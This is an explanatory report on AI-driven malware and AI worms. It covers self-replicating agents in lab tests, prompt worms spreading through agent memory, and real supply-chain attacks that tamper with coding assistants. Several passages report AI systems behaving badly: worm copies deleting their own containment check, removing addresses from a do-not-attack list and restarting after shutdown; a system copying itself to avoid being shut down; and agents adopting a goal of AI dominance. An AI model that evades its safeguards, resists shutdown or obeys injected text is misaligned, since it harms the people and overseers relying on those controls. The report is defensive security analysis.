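PROMPTFLUX's author had switched off the part of the malware that replaced its code. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) nevertheless called it "self-evolving", going further than the opening of Google's November 2025 report, which said that adversaries were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

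Google's own table listed five malware families and marked two of them, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, as experimental. The headline was true, because the other three had appeared in real operations. FRUITSHELL contained text intended to mislead AI-based security software, and QUIETVAULT used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for secrets. Of the three, only PROMPTSTEAL used the technique that attracted most of the attention, which was calling an online model for commands during an attack.

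The company's other statements about the same report were milder. Google (2025) wrote in a short summary that adversaries were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Sandra Joyce, who runs the threat intelligence group, also used the word "experimenting" in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, although she too spoke of a new phase.

The February 2026 report added HONESTCUE, but Google had seen no experimental technique revolutionise the threat. It expected more testing and treated the malware samples as early signs of what attackers might do later.

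By May, Google was describing industrial-scale use of AI and presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards malware that acts without human supervision. PROMPTSPY does navigate a phone without a person choosing each tap, but it is some way from running an attack by itself, since it also has a command server and lets its operators control the phone remotely.

The same report contained firmer evidence of AI in live operations, but for a different kind of malware. Attackers linked to Russia had used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. A model had apparently written large amounts of useless code to disguise both. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Neither program needed a model while it ran, so both are ordinary malware written with AI help. Such malware gets some of the same disguise as malware that calls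 a model, but the attacker doesn't have to keep an API key working.

In November 2026, Google was focusing mainly on multi-agent systems that attackers direct at their targets, according to the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. An attacker can run these systems without installing a model-calling program on the victim's computer.

### Revoking access

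Malware that uses a commercial model depends on an API key, a weakness that Morris's worm didn't have. The malware sends the key with every request, and the key identifies the account making the request. If the provider cancels the key, every copy of the malware that uses it gets an error message instead of commands. The provider doesn't need access to the infected computers or even a list of them.

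A provider can cut malware off from its model, much as a domain stopped WannaCry, but this does not depend on a mistake by the attacker. An API needs some way to identify its customers, and the provider can always refuse to serve one. A key written into the malware is also easy to trace, because an analyst needs only one copy to find the key and report it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX after finding it. Raz and colleagues avoided commercial models in their experiments partly because they expected a provider to revoke their keys.

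Attackers can, however, get more keys. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen ones, in which case cancelling them would also have interrupted service for the rightful owners. Google's February report describes a thriving black market in stolen access to AI services. But if the key is fixed in the program, the attacker also has to find a way to update the copies already on victims' computers.

PROMPTSPY was built to solve this problem. TechRadar reported ESET's finding that the malware's prompt and AI configuration could not change while it ran. Google's later analysis also found a fixed prompt, but it found that operators could replace the Gemini keys through the command server without reinstalling the malware. If Google is right, revoking a key stops PROMPTSPY from using Gemini only until its operators send another.

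If the key is blocked, the malware needs a replacement from its command server. Defenders can prevent installed copies from receiving one by blocking the server as well. They have to act quickly, because the operators can also use the existing server to switch the malware to a different one.

CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't use that server but depends on four providers. Suppose each has a 90% chance of cancelling the malware's key within a week, and they act independently. The chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a program that can continue with any one of them would keep some access about a third of the time. The chance of cutting it off completely would be higher if a provider that found the malware warned the other three.

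Cancelling a key stops only the functions that depend on the model. PROMPTSPY could still record the screen without Gemini, and a finished version of PROMPTFLUX could still copy itself to a USB stick, though it could no longer use the model to disguise its code. Cancelling a key also doesn't help if the malware uses a model on a computer that the attacker controls.

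## Can a worm run by an AI spread through a network on its own?

An AI-run worm can spread through a network without human help, at least in a laboratory. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto described one that worked out its own attack on each machine and infected most of a test network within a week. It used an open-weight model, so no provider could have stopped it by cancelling an API key. But the researchers had planted at least one security flaw on every machine, and nobody was defending the network.

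Two other groups have tested parts of the same process. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had AI agents break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai first tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and later whether they could break into servers.

### How the Toronto worm works

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could plan attacks well enough to keep a worm spreading. Most earlier research on AI hacking had used large commercial models, which need far too much computing power for malware to carry. The team instead used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They did not retrain the model and have not named it.

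A model this small often loses track of passwords it has found, repeats attacks that have already failed and writes code with errors. Much of the team's work therefore went into the *harness*, the conventional software that connects the model to its tools. The harness divides the attack into stages, records what has failed and supplies technical facts that a small model lacks. It also makes the model try something else when it isn't making progress.

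The worm checks what software each new machine is running and looks for a weakness. It tries to get in and gain administrator control, then installs a copy of itself, which looks for more targets. The copies share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

The design has two tiers because most computers cannot run the model. If the worm takes over a machine with a powerful GPU, it installs the model there. A copy on a weaker machine, such as an office printer, sends queries to one of the GPU machines and carries out the instructions it gets back. The worm can therefore spread to devices that cannot run the model and use them to reach others. If one GPU machine goes offline, the copies are supposed to switch to another.

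### Fifteen weeks in a fake company

The test network, FakeCorp, consisted of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones: 25 Linux machines, four Windows servers and four simple devices, including a printer and a camera. Some had well-known software flaws, such as the one WannaCry used. Others had mistakes that no software update would fix, such as an unchanged default password.

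In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm had no map of the network, but the researchers supplied login details for at least two of the machines.

| What the worm achieved | Average number of machines | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

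The worm took over 70% of the network, or about 71% after allowing for a set-up error that made one machine impossible to take over in ten of the 15 runs. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but this appears to be a slip. That figure is the share of machines taken over among those whose weakness the worm had identified (23.1 of 31.3).

The worm did much better over a week than on any single attempt. It identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, but the paper gives a success rate of only 44% for the next stage, gaining control. The machine-by-machine counts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about one in three. The 44% figure probably leaves out attempts that had already failed to find the weakness. Once the worm had control, it copied itself 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had written for that job.

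In two-thirds of the failures at the second stage, the model chose the right approach but its attack code didn't work. It had particular trouble with web applications and Windows machines. The worm broke into one machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs, but into another only once in 54 attempts. Failed attempts did little to hold it back because another copy could try again later and nobody was watching for repeated attacks. On a defended network, dozens of failed attempts on the same server would probably be detected.

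Better models would presumably write fewer faulty attacks. The model tested was already about a year old and small by the standards of its time, so higher success rates are possible.

### Flaws that were newer than the model

To test whether the worm could pick up new exploits after its release, the team gave three machines flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. FakeCorp had no internet connection, so the researchers supplied published information about the flaws for the worm to look up. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%.

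This is one of the paper's most important results, but it is narrower than it may sound. For two of the three machines, the information included public instructions for exploiting the flaw. The worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two and 13 of 27 on the third. So the model could apply new instructions to a real target without a person's help, which is hard for a program. It did not have to discover an unknown flaw, and Guan and colleagues argue that this ability is unnecessary because most real attacks rely on known flaws and careless settings.

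*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work but gave the team feedback on the paper. Lie called the work a "wake-up call" and said that the worm could learn, unlike its predecessors. It learns by keeping notes, looking things up and sharing passwords, but the model does not change as the worm attacks more machines.

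### How fast it spread

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. It is possible to turn this into an average doubling time and compare it with Slammer's:

average doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(final number ÷ starting number)

Counting the machine it started from, the worm went from 1 machine to about 17.5 in five days and to 21.4 in seven. This gives

first five days: 5 ÷ log₂(17.5) ≈ 1.2 days

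full week: 7 ÷ log₂(21.4) ≈ 1.6 days

The number of machines infected by the Toronto worm doubled about every day and a half on average. Slammer's doubled every 8.5 seconds, roughly 15,000 times faster. Slammer spread faster because each infection took less work. It sent every address the same tiny program, whereas the Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for every machine it attacked.

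The worm did not spread exponentially, so an average doubling time is only a rough guide. Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first, which works out at about three machines a day, and then slowed when the machines left were the difficult ones. New copies in FakeCorp seem to have added little to the speed of the outbreak, unlike Slammer's early copies.

This may be because the researchers ran all 15 experiments at the same time on a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which allowed each worm about ten requests to the model at once. More copies of a worm would then mean a longer queue. A real worm that gained a GPU with every few victims could speed up as it spread, but it might start with a single GPU, which would make its first days slower than in the test.

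### Was the computing power really stolen?

The paper's boldest claim is that the worm can run its model on its victims' hardware, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing and there is no central point to shut down. The 15 main runs didn't test this. When the worm captured one of the five machines that stood in for GPU computers, it launched extra copies there, but the model kept running in the researchers' shared pool. All requests to the model went back through the chain of infected machines to the one where the worm had started, so unplugging that machine would have cut off every copy from the model.

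The team tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator passwords for the five GPU machines and having it set up the model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when it only had to install an ordinary copy of itself that used a model running elsewhere. Both parts of the design work, but the main experiments did not show a worm spreading for a week on computing power it had captured.

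The worm would also need to find a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory to run its model. Guan and colleagues put the price of such chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. They estimate that Nvidia, the main manufacturer, shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of which have enough memory. Cloud companies and research centres have plenty of them, but an ordinary office may have none, so a worm there would depend on a machine elsewhere.

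### What the researchers left out

Guan and colleagues deliberately made the worm easy to detect. It does not encrypt its messages, disguise its code or delete its traces from a machine's records. FakeCorp had no antivirus software or other active defences, and every machine could connect to every other one. In a real company, the vulnerable machines would be scattered among many that were properly maintained.

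For these reasons, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt on its own than that it can stay hidden. That seems right. The worm adapted to a wide range of machines, but the experiment left out the disguises, which a criminal would have no reason to do. Whether the worm could adapt as well while hiding from a security team is unknown.

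### Losing control on a small scale

The researchers did not instruct the worm to alter its safety features, but it sometimes did. Its code contained a list of addresses it must not attack, and copies of the worm removed a machine from the list when they were about to target it. Another check was meant to stop the worm from starting outside the laboratory. This check malfunctioned on some systems, and several times a parent copy deleted it so that a new copy could run. In two runs, the worm also arranged for a copy to restart after somebody shut it down.

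None of this let the worm escape. The researchers had assumed that it would gain full control of the virtual machines, so they put the main barriers on the physical computers that ran them, where the worm could not reach. The safety features in the worm's own code were only an extra precaution, and relying on them would have been risky.

The most dramatic run came from a more ordinary mistake, when somebody packed the worm with a file of administrator passwords for the whole of FakeCorp. The worm found the passwords, passed them to all its copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again.

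The researchers left this run out of their results, and the outbreak never went beyond the isolated network. But they failed to remove the worm at the first attempt, even though they had written it and owned every machine it could reach. The difficulty had little to do with AI, since shutting down a worm's copies one at a time works only if none are overlooked.

### Carrying the whole model along

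Most copies of the Toronto worm relied on a model running on another machine. In an experiment at Palisade Research, published a month earlier, each new copy had its own model (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

In one test, an AI agent received a single written instruction to break into a server and install a working model there. Without human help, the agent had to find a flaw in a web application, obtain the server's login details, copy over the model's files and harness, and start the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

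The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their files stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models could break in and set it up. Palisade left refusals out of its success rates, but the last column of the table counts them as failures.

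| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
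| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but then usually failed to transfer the model or get it working. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 runs, but in half of them it never started the second agent that was supposed to copy the model. Setting up a large model on an unfamiliar computer is fiddly for people too, and the newer models were better at it.

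The refusals were an unreliable barrier. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first server, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third. Whether a model agreed also depended on how the researchers described the task. An attacker who is refused can ask again, so the success rates that exclude refusals are probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

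### Four machines on three continents

Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could attack the next machine. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The servers had different flaws, so it isn't clear whether the copies worked less well or the tasks were harder.

For the most realistic test, the team rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first server and left it alone. It broke into the second server and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes for each new machine. The copy on the fourth server was working and could have continued if there had been another target.

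This was one successful chain and not a success rate. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts on the first test server. If it had the same chance at each of three steps, with one attempt at each, a full chain would succeed about once in 27 tries:

(1/3)³ = 1/27 ≈ 4%

The researchers had also removed several difficulties that a real attack would face. Each server had a powerful GPU and one easy flaw, and the web application contained the login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The settings on each server directed the agent to the next one, so it didn't have to look for victims. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

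An outbreak grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If one attempt in three succeeds, each copy would need to find more than three suitable servers on average. A worm that needs an expensive GPU can infect far fewer machines than Slammer could.

The AI worm also has to transfer far more data. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. A transfer that large would stand out in many offices, though less so at a company that regularly moves AI models. Someone would still have to notice it, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, which is longer than either experiment lasted.

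Palisade has published a simulator that shows how such agents might spread across the world. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator assumes the agents could hack and spread as effectively in reality as in the tests. The tests don't support that assumption, because they left out the search for victims and all the usual defences.

### Eleven of 32 systems at Fudan

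The Fudan group had tested copying much earlier, in its first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The group tested two open-weight models and counted a copy only if it could do everything the original could and kept running independently. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* reports that Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine.

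The group then repeated the experiment with 32 models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of them copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and could run on a personal computer. It succeeded once, while a model with 123 billion parameters succeeded seven times.

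A system that could copy itself 10% of the time would still fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore have been able to copy themselves, which would make the count of 11 too low.

But the task did not require the AI to break into another device, which a worm would have to do. The researchers told the AI to copy itself to a device that it already had permission to use, so it only had to log in, transfer its files, install the missing software and start the new copy. The "device" was a separate environment on the same physical server. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the first paper, accepts the result but describes it more modestly as copying onto other filesystems.

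OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, more capable models could not complete similar tasks. The harness probably accounts for some of the difference. Pan and colleagues describe theirs as generic, with no special design for dangerous capabilities, but the project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, calls it "optimized" to bring out as much of the model's ability as possible. The Toronto team similarly concluded from its own work that testing a model without a good harness can badly underestimate what it can do.

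In June 2026, some of the same researchers published a test of the missing part, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It set 19 models against 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known vulnerability and one or three without any. The AI received only the server's address, so it had to work out which program was vulnerable and how to attack it. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and more capable models generally did better.

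This was a harder break-in than Palisade's, where there was only one program to attack. But nobody was defending the server, and the test ended as soon as the AI could run commands on it, so the AI didn't have to copy itself or move to another machine. Luo and colleagues found that the best models rarely failed because of poor reasoning. The models failed mainly because their tools were inadequate or they used the tools badly, and better tools are easier to supply than a better model.

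### Did any of these systems want to spread?

The Toronto researchers built their worm to spread, and Palisade instructed its agents to copy themselves, so neither experiment tested whether an AI would do this of its own accord. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts saw Palisade's results as a sign of where hacking tools are heading, not as a case of AI escaping human control.

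Pan and colleagues came closer to testing an AI's own inclinations. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to, which the researchers describe as a spontaneous decision. But they had built the scenario around a threat to the system's task, so the result is weak evidence of how often an AI would copy itself in normal use. In another scenario, the AI avoided being shut down because the researchers had told it to.

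Further evidence discussed by Air and colleagues is mixed. In a 2025 experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they came under pressure at work and had access to a group of computers. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but when it asked models to copy themselves, their success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to copy themselves.

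In Palisade's four-server chain, a person wrote the goal once, and each copy passed the same text on to the next. A criminal's worm could work the same way, without a goal of its own.

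## Can AI assistants pass an infection to one another?

AI assistants can infect one another, as several research teams have shown on test networks. The teams used prompt worms, which are pieces of text that assistants obey and pass on. Guan and colleagues distinguish these from their own Toronto worm, in which the language model is the attacker, not the target. The closest real-world case is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through a public library of software. Later versions tampered with programmers' AI assistants, but the worm spread using stolen login details.

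### Why text can infect an agent

A language model receives its owner's request, its standing rules and the email it is supposed to summarise as one stream of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions, so it might follow one that somebody has put in the email. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called *prompt injection*.

Two features of agents allow an injected instruction to persist and spread. Many agents keep notes in files and reload them at the start of each session, so an instruction that gets into the notes is loaded again in later sessions. Agents also act with their owner's permissions, so if an agent can send messages and run programs for its owner, it can do the same for whoever wrote the instruction.

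Suppose each member of a team has an agent in a shared chat, and a stranger posts a message containing hidden instructions. Anna's agent reads the message and copies the instructions into its notes. The next morning it reloads the notes and follows the instructions, perhaps by collecting passwords from Anna's computer. The instructions also tell it to include the same text in its next post. Ben's agent reads that post, which now comes from a colleague's agent, and copies the instructions into its own notes, and the process repeats.

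### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) gave the first demonstration of an infection spreading between AI assistants. They named their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. To test it, they built an email assistant and loaded it with real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company.

Before writing an email, the assistant searched the user's old messages and gave the relevant ones to the model. One of the old messages contained the worm. If the search returned that message, the model wrote the email as usual, then added private information from other messages and a copy of the worm. The recipient's assistant stored the email with the recipient's other messages, where a later search could find it.

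When the search supplied 20 old emails, the worm caused a new infection about 20% of the time, both for replies and for drafts that the assistant expanded. Its success depended heavily on whether the search found it. In one test, the search found the worm 77% of the time when it opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, compared with 20% when it opened with friendly greetings. An attacker could therefore improve the odds by mentioning the victim's employer.

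When the search found the worm, the model copied the worm's text and added private information more than 90% of the time until the 11th recipient in a chain. By the 20th, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%.

Morris II was of little use to a thief because it sent private information to the next recipient rather than the attacker. Its text was also visible in the email, so a person who checked the draft might notice it. Cohen and colleagues tested a filter that looks for suspicious similarities between a model's input and output. The filter caught every worm in the main test but wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases, which would mean about 15 false alarms in an office that handles 1,000 emails a day.

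### Worms that stay in an agent's files

Later researchers attacked agents that people actually use. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and connects to chat apps, had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies of it on a private network.

An infected agent tried to get another agent to add the worm to a file of standing rules, which OpenClaw reloads whenever it starts. It could send the worm's text directly, share a link to a web page or recommend an add-on. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the text got into the file, the harmful instruction ran after a restart and the newly infected agent passed the worm on.

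The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five models, none made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Add-ons were the most successful route, at 82%, but the researchers had pre-installed the packages, which may have made it easier. Allowing up to three attempts also helped, raising the success rate with DeepSeek's model from 54% to 78%. Some agents refused to run the harmful instruction but still passed the worm on.

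The average number of new infections that one infected agent causes in a round of contacts is

R = k × p

where k is the number of uninfected agents it contacts and p is the chance of infecting each one. Zhang and colleagues assume that k is 5, which gives an R of 2 for the most resistant model (5 × 0.40) and 4.2 for the least (5 × 0.84). Their simulation therefore has the worm reaching nearly all 40,000 installations. But they did not measure k, and they treat all the installations as one evenly connected network. An agent that talks only to its owner has a k of zero.

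OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm completely by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach. None of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary protection switched on.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, looked for the same weakness in three open-source agent platforms, which they have not named while the makers work on repairs. Their program searched the platforms' code for files that an agent can write to and later reload, and found 31. The contents of 26 reached the model as part of the user's request, and models obeyed text loaded this way more readily than text loaded as background rules.

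The worm used a kind of to-do list that the agent checks at regular intervals. After the first message, the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything or talking to the agent. It infected a chain of three agents on each platform and another chain that crossed between platforms. An agent with few permissions could also pass the worm to one that could run programs, and that second agent then carried out the attacker's orders.

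This is good evidence that the worm can move between products, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. Zha and Wang report that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time, but do not give the number of attempts. *AgentWorm* has far better statistics.

### Blocking the cycle

Taking away an agent's permissions is a crude defence. In Zha and Wang's tests, an agent that could not send messages stayed infected but did not infect other agents. An agent that could not write files did not stay infected, but it could still pass the worm on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented the agent from doing most of its useful work.

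Zha and Wang instead target the order of events. Untrusted text enters a file at time t₁, the model reads the file at t₂ and the agent does something risky at t₃. A worm that lives in files needs all three steps, with

t₁ < t₂ < t₃

The software around the model tracks which files contain untrusted text and stops the model from reading them while the agent can send messages or run programs. The agent cannot change its core rules, and only short, structured entries can go into its trusted memory. After reading an outside email or web page, the agent may summarise the contents but needs approval for anything risky. Because the model never decides which text is safe, a persuasive message cannot override these rules.

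The defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three platforms. They also proved mathematically that no worm can complete the cycle if the software intercepts every relevant read and every risky action and never loses track of untrusted text. Those conditions are hard to meet when an agent has direct access to a computer's files.

Zha and Wang say that normal work continued, but they have not published figures for any slowdown. The need for approval could be a bigger problem. Many people want an assistant so that it can answer outside emails without asking, and someone who gets fifty approval requests a day may stop reading them.

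### What happens to the message

A worm that spreads as text can change as agents pass it on. Zhang and colleagues tested chains of up to five infections and found that a directly copied message caused three on average, compared with 4.8 for an add-on. The add-on's file stayed the same, but the agents reworded the message until an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this drift by having agents spread beliefs and goals through conversation. In one experiment, they instructed one of six agents on a shared programming project to promote a cause. A love of whales spread easily among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, which left their work to design a whale translation project. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those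 running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In longer chains, the message often kept spreading after losing its original point. One that promoted American dominance ended up stressing the importance of the agents' own operating system. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a specific result. The most successful messages avoided this change by including an instruction to copy the text word for word, but exact copies are also the easiest for a filter like the one for Morris II to detect.

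A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, call the risk "real but currently limited". That fits the other evidence, in which attacks have succeeded most often against small, old or unusually compliant models.

### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud attacked real victims and spread by itself. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library of ready-made code packages that programmers download. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported more than 500 compromised packages.

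The original Shai-Hulud worm searched a programmer's computer for login keys. If it found one for npm, it logged in as that programmer, added itself to the programmer's other packages and published them as new versions. Anyone who installed one of these could become the next victim. Shai-Hulud was an ordinary worm that needed no language model and spread because programmers trusted one another's packages.

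A version found in February 2026, SANDWORM_MODE, also targeted AI assistants. It came in 19 packages, many with names that resembled popular software. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), it added a fake set of tools to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding assistants. The tools contained hidden instructions to read and collect files of passwords and keys for theft. The malware could also use a language model on the victim's computer to disguise its code, but its makers had switched that function off.

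SANDWORM_MODE combined a worm with prompt injection, but it was not a prompt worm, because the hidden instructions helped it steal and did not include a command for the assistant to pass them on. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) explains that it spread by using stolen credentials to alter the victim's projects and packages.

The next big wave, Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 11 May 2026. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* counted more than 170 infected packages in npm and PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. The worm changed Claude Code's settings so that it would run again after the victim had removed the infected package. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how opening an infected project in Claude Code started a planted program. This did not depend on how the model responded to any text, so a model better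 at rejecting malicious instructions would not have prevented it.

Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports two things that made the outbreak harder to control. If the victim cancelled the stolen key, which is normally one of the first things to do, the malware deleted everything in the victim's home folder. On 12 May, somebody also published the worm's code, so its makers could no longer decide who used it, and later outbreaks could come from other groups.

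In August, Microsoft found another variant in more than 400 npm packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* counted over 440 and estimated that the projects depending on them had more than 2 billion downloads a month, which measures possible exposure rather than infections. Five days after the outbreak, five code repositories were still distributing infected settings files for coding assistants. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a known version of the worm turned up in four more npm releases in September. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) reported that it reached the company Tensorlake's official package in October.

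### Attacks through the victim's own assistant

Other attackers have used AI assistants without making them infect one another. The malware QUIETVAULT stole login keys for npm and GitHub, a website where programmers store code. It also used victims' own AI tools to look for other secrets, so it did not need its own API key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it uploaded what it found to a public page on GitHub.

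Attackers can also reach an assistant through add-ons. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* covers research by the security company Acronis, which found that the add-ons posed as useful programs but installed software that stole information, mined cryptocurrency or gave attackers access to the computer. An OpenClaw add-on can contain both instructions and code, and it can use any permission the owner has already given the agent.

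Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes how a suspected North Korean group used a coding assistant's settings to attack cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. Fake recruiters first tricked people into running harmful scripts. The attackers then got into the companies' code repositories and altered the settings files for Claude Code. When somebody launched the assistant in one of those repositories, it downloaded SOMBERMEME, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer.

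| Attack on real systems | Did it spread by itself? | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Yes, with stolen login keys | None needed |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Yes, with stolen login keys | Hidden instructions made assistants collect secrets |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Yes, with stolen login keys | An assistant's settings restarted the worm |
| QUIETVAULT | Google describes no self-spreading | The victim's AI tools searched for secrets |
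| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | No sign of it; users or agents installed them | The agent's permissions gave the malware access |
| SOMBERMEME | No sign of it; attackers altered the files | Launching an assistant downloaded the malware |

None of the reports on these attacks documents a prompt worm outside research. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, March 2026) describes a near case. An attacker had tampered with the software package for Cline, a coding assistant, so that it installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 computers. Lemmer-Webber saw this as a hint of an agent worm but not yet an example of one.

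*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, describes AgentHopper, a research demonstration in which an infection spread among coding assistants through shared code repositories. Criminals could try the same thing, but they may have had little reason to. A stolen login key works whichever model the victim uses, while a malicious prompt may fail on some models or lose its meaning when an agent rewords it.

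## What have criminals and states done with AI in real break-ins?

Criminals and state-backed groups have used AI agents to survey networks, write exploits, steal data and set ransom demands, but none of these agents was a worm. In the first detailed cases, from 2025, people directed the agent or approved its main steps. By late 2026 at least one attacker had automated everything from studying a new patch to attacking websites that had not installed it.

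Attackers have to choose a victim, find a way in, do the work inside the network and, if the aim is extortion, demand money. AI has taken over some of these jobs much more than others.

### Extortion with a coding assistant

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs as well as write them. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used it to steal data and extort money from organisations in several countries. The company calls the operation GTG-2002. According to The Japan Times (2025), it affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

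Claude surveyed networks, collected login details and helped steal data. Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude* adds that Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote tailored ransom notes.

Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might previously have taken a team. OODAloop also quotes him describing Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end", but Claude did not work alone. Anthropic later explained that people were still closely directing the work, and that the intrusions started from compromised VPNs, the connections that staff use to reach an office network from elsewhere.

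### Espionage with human approval

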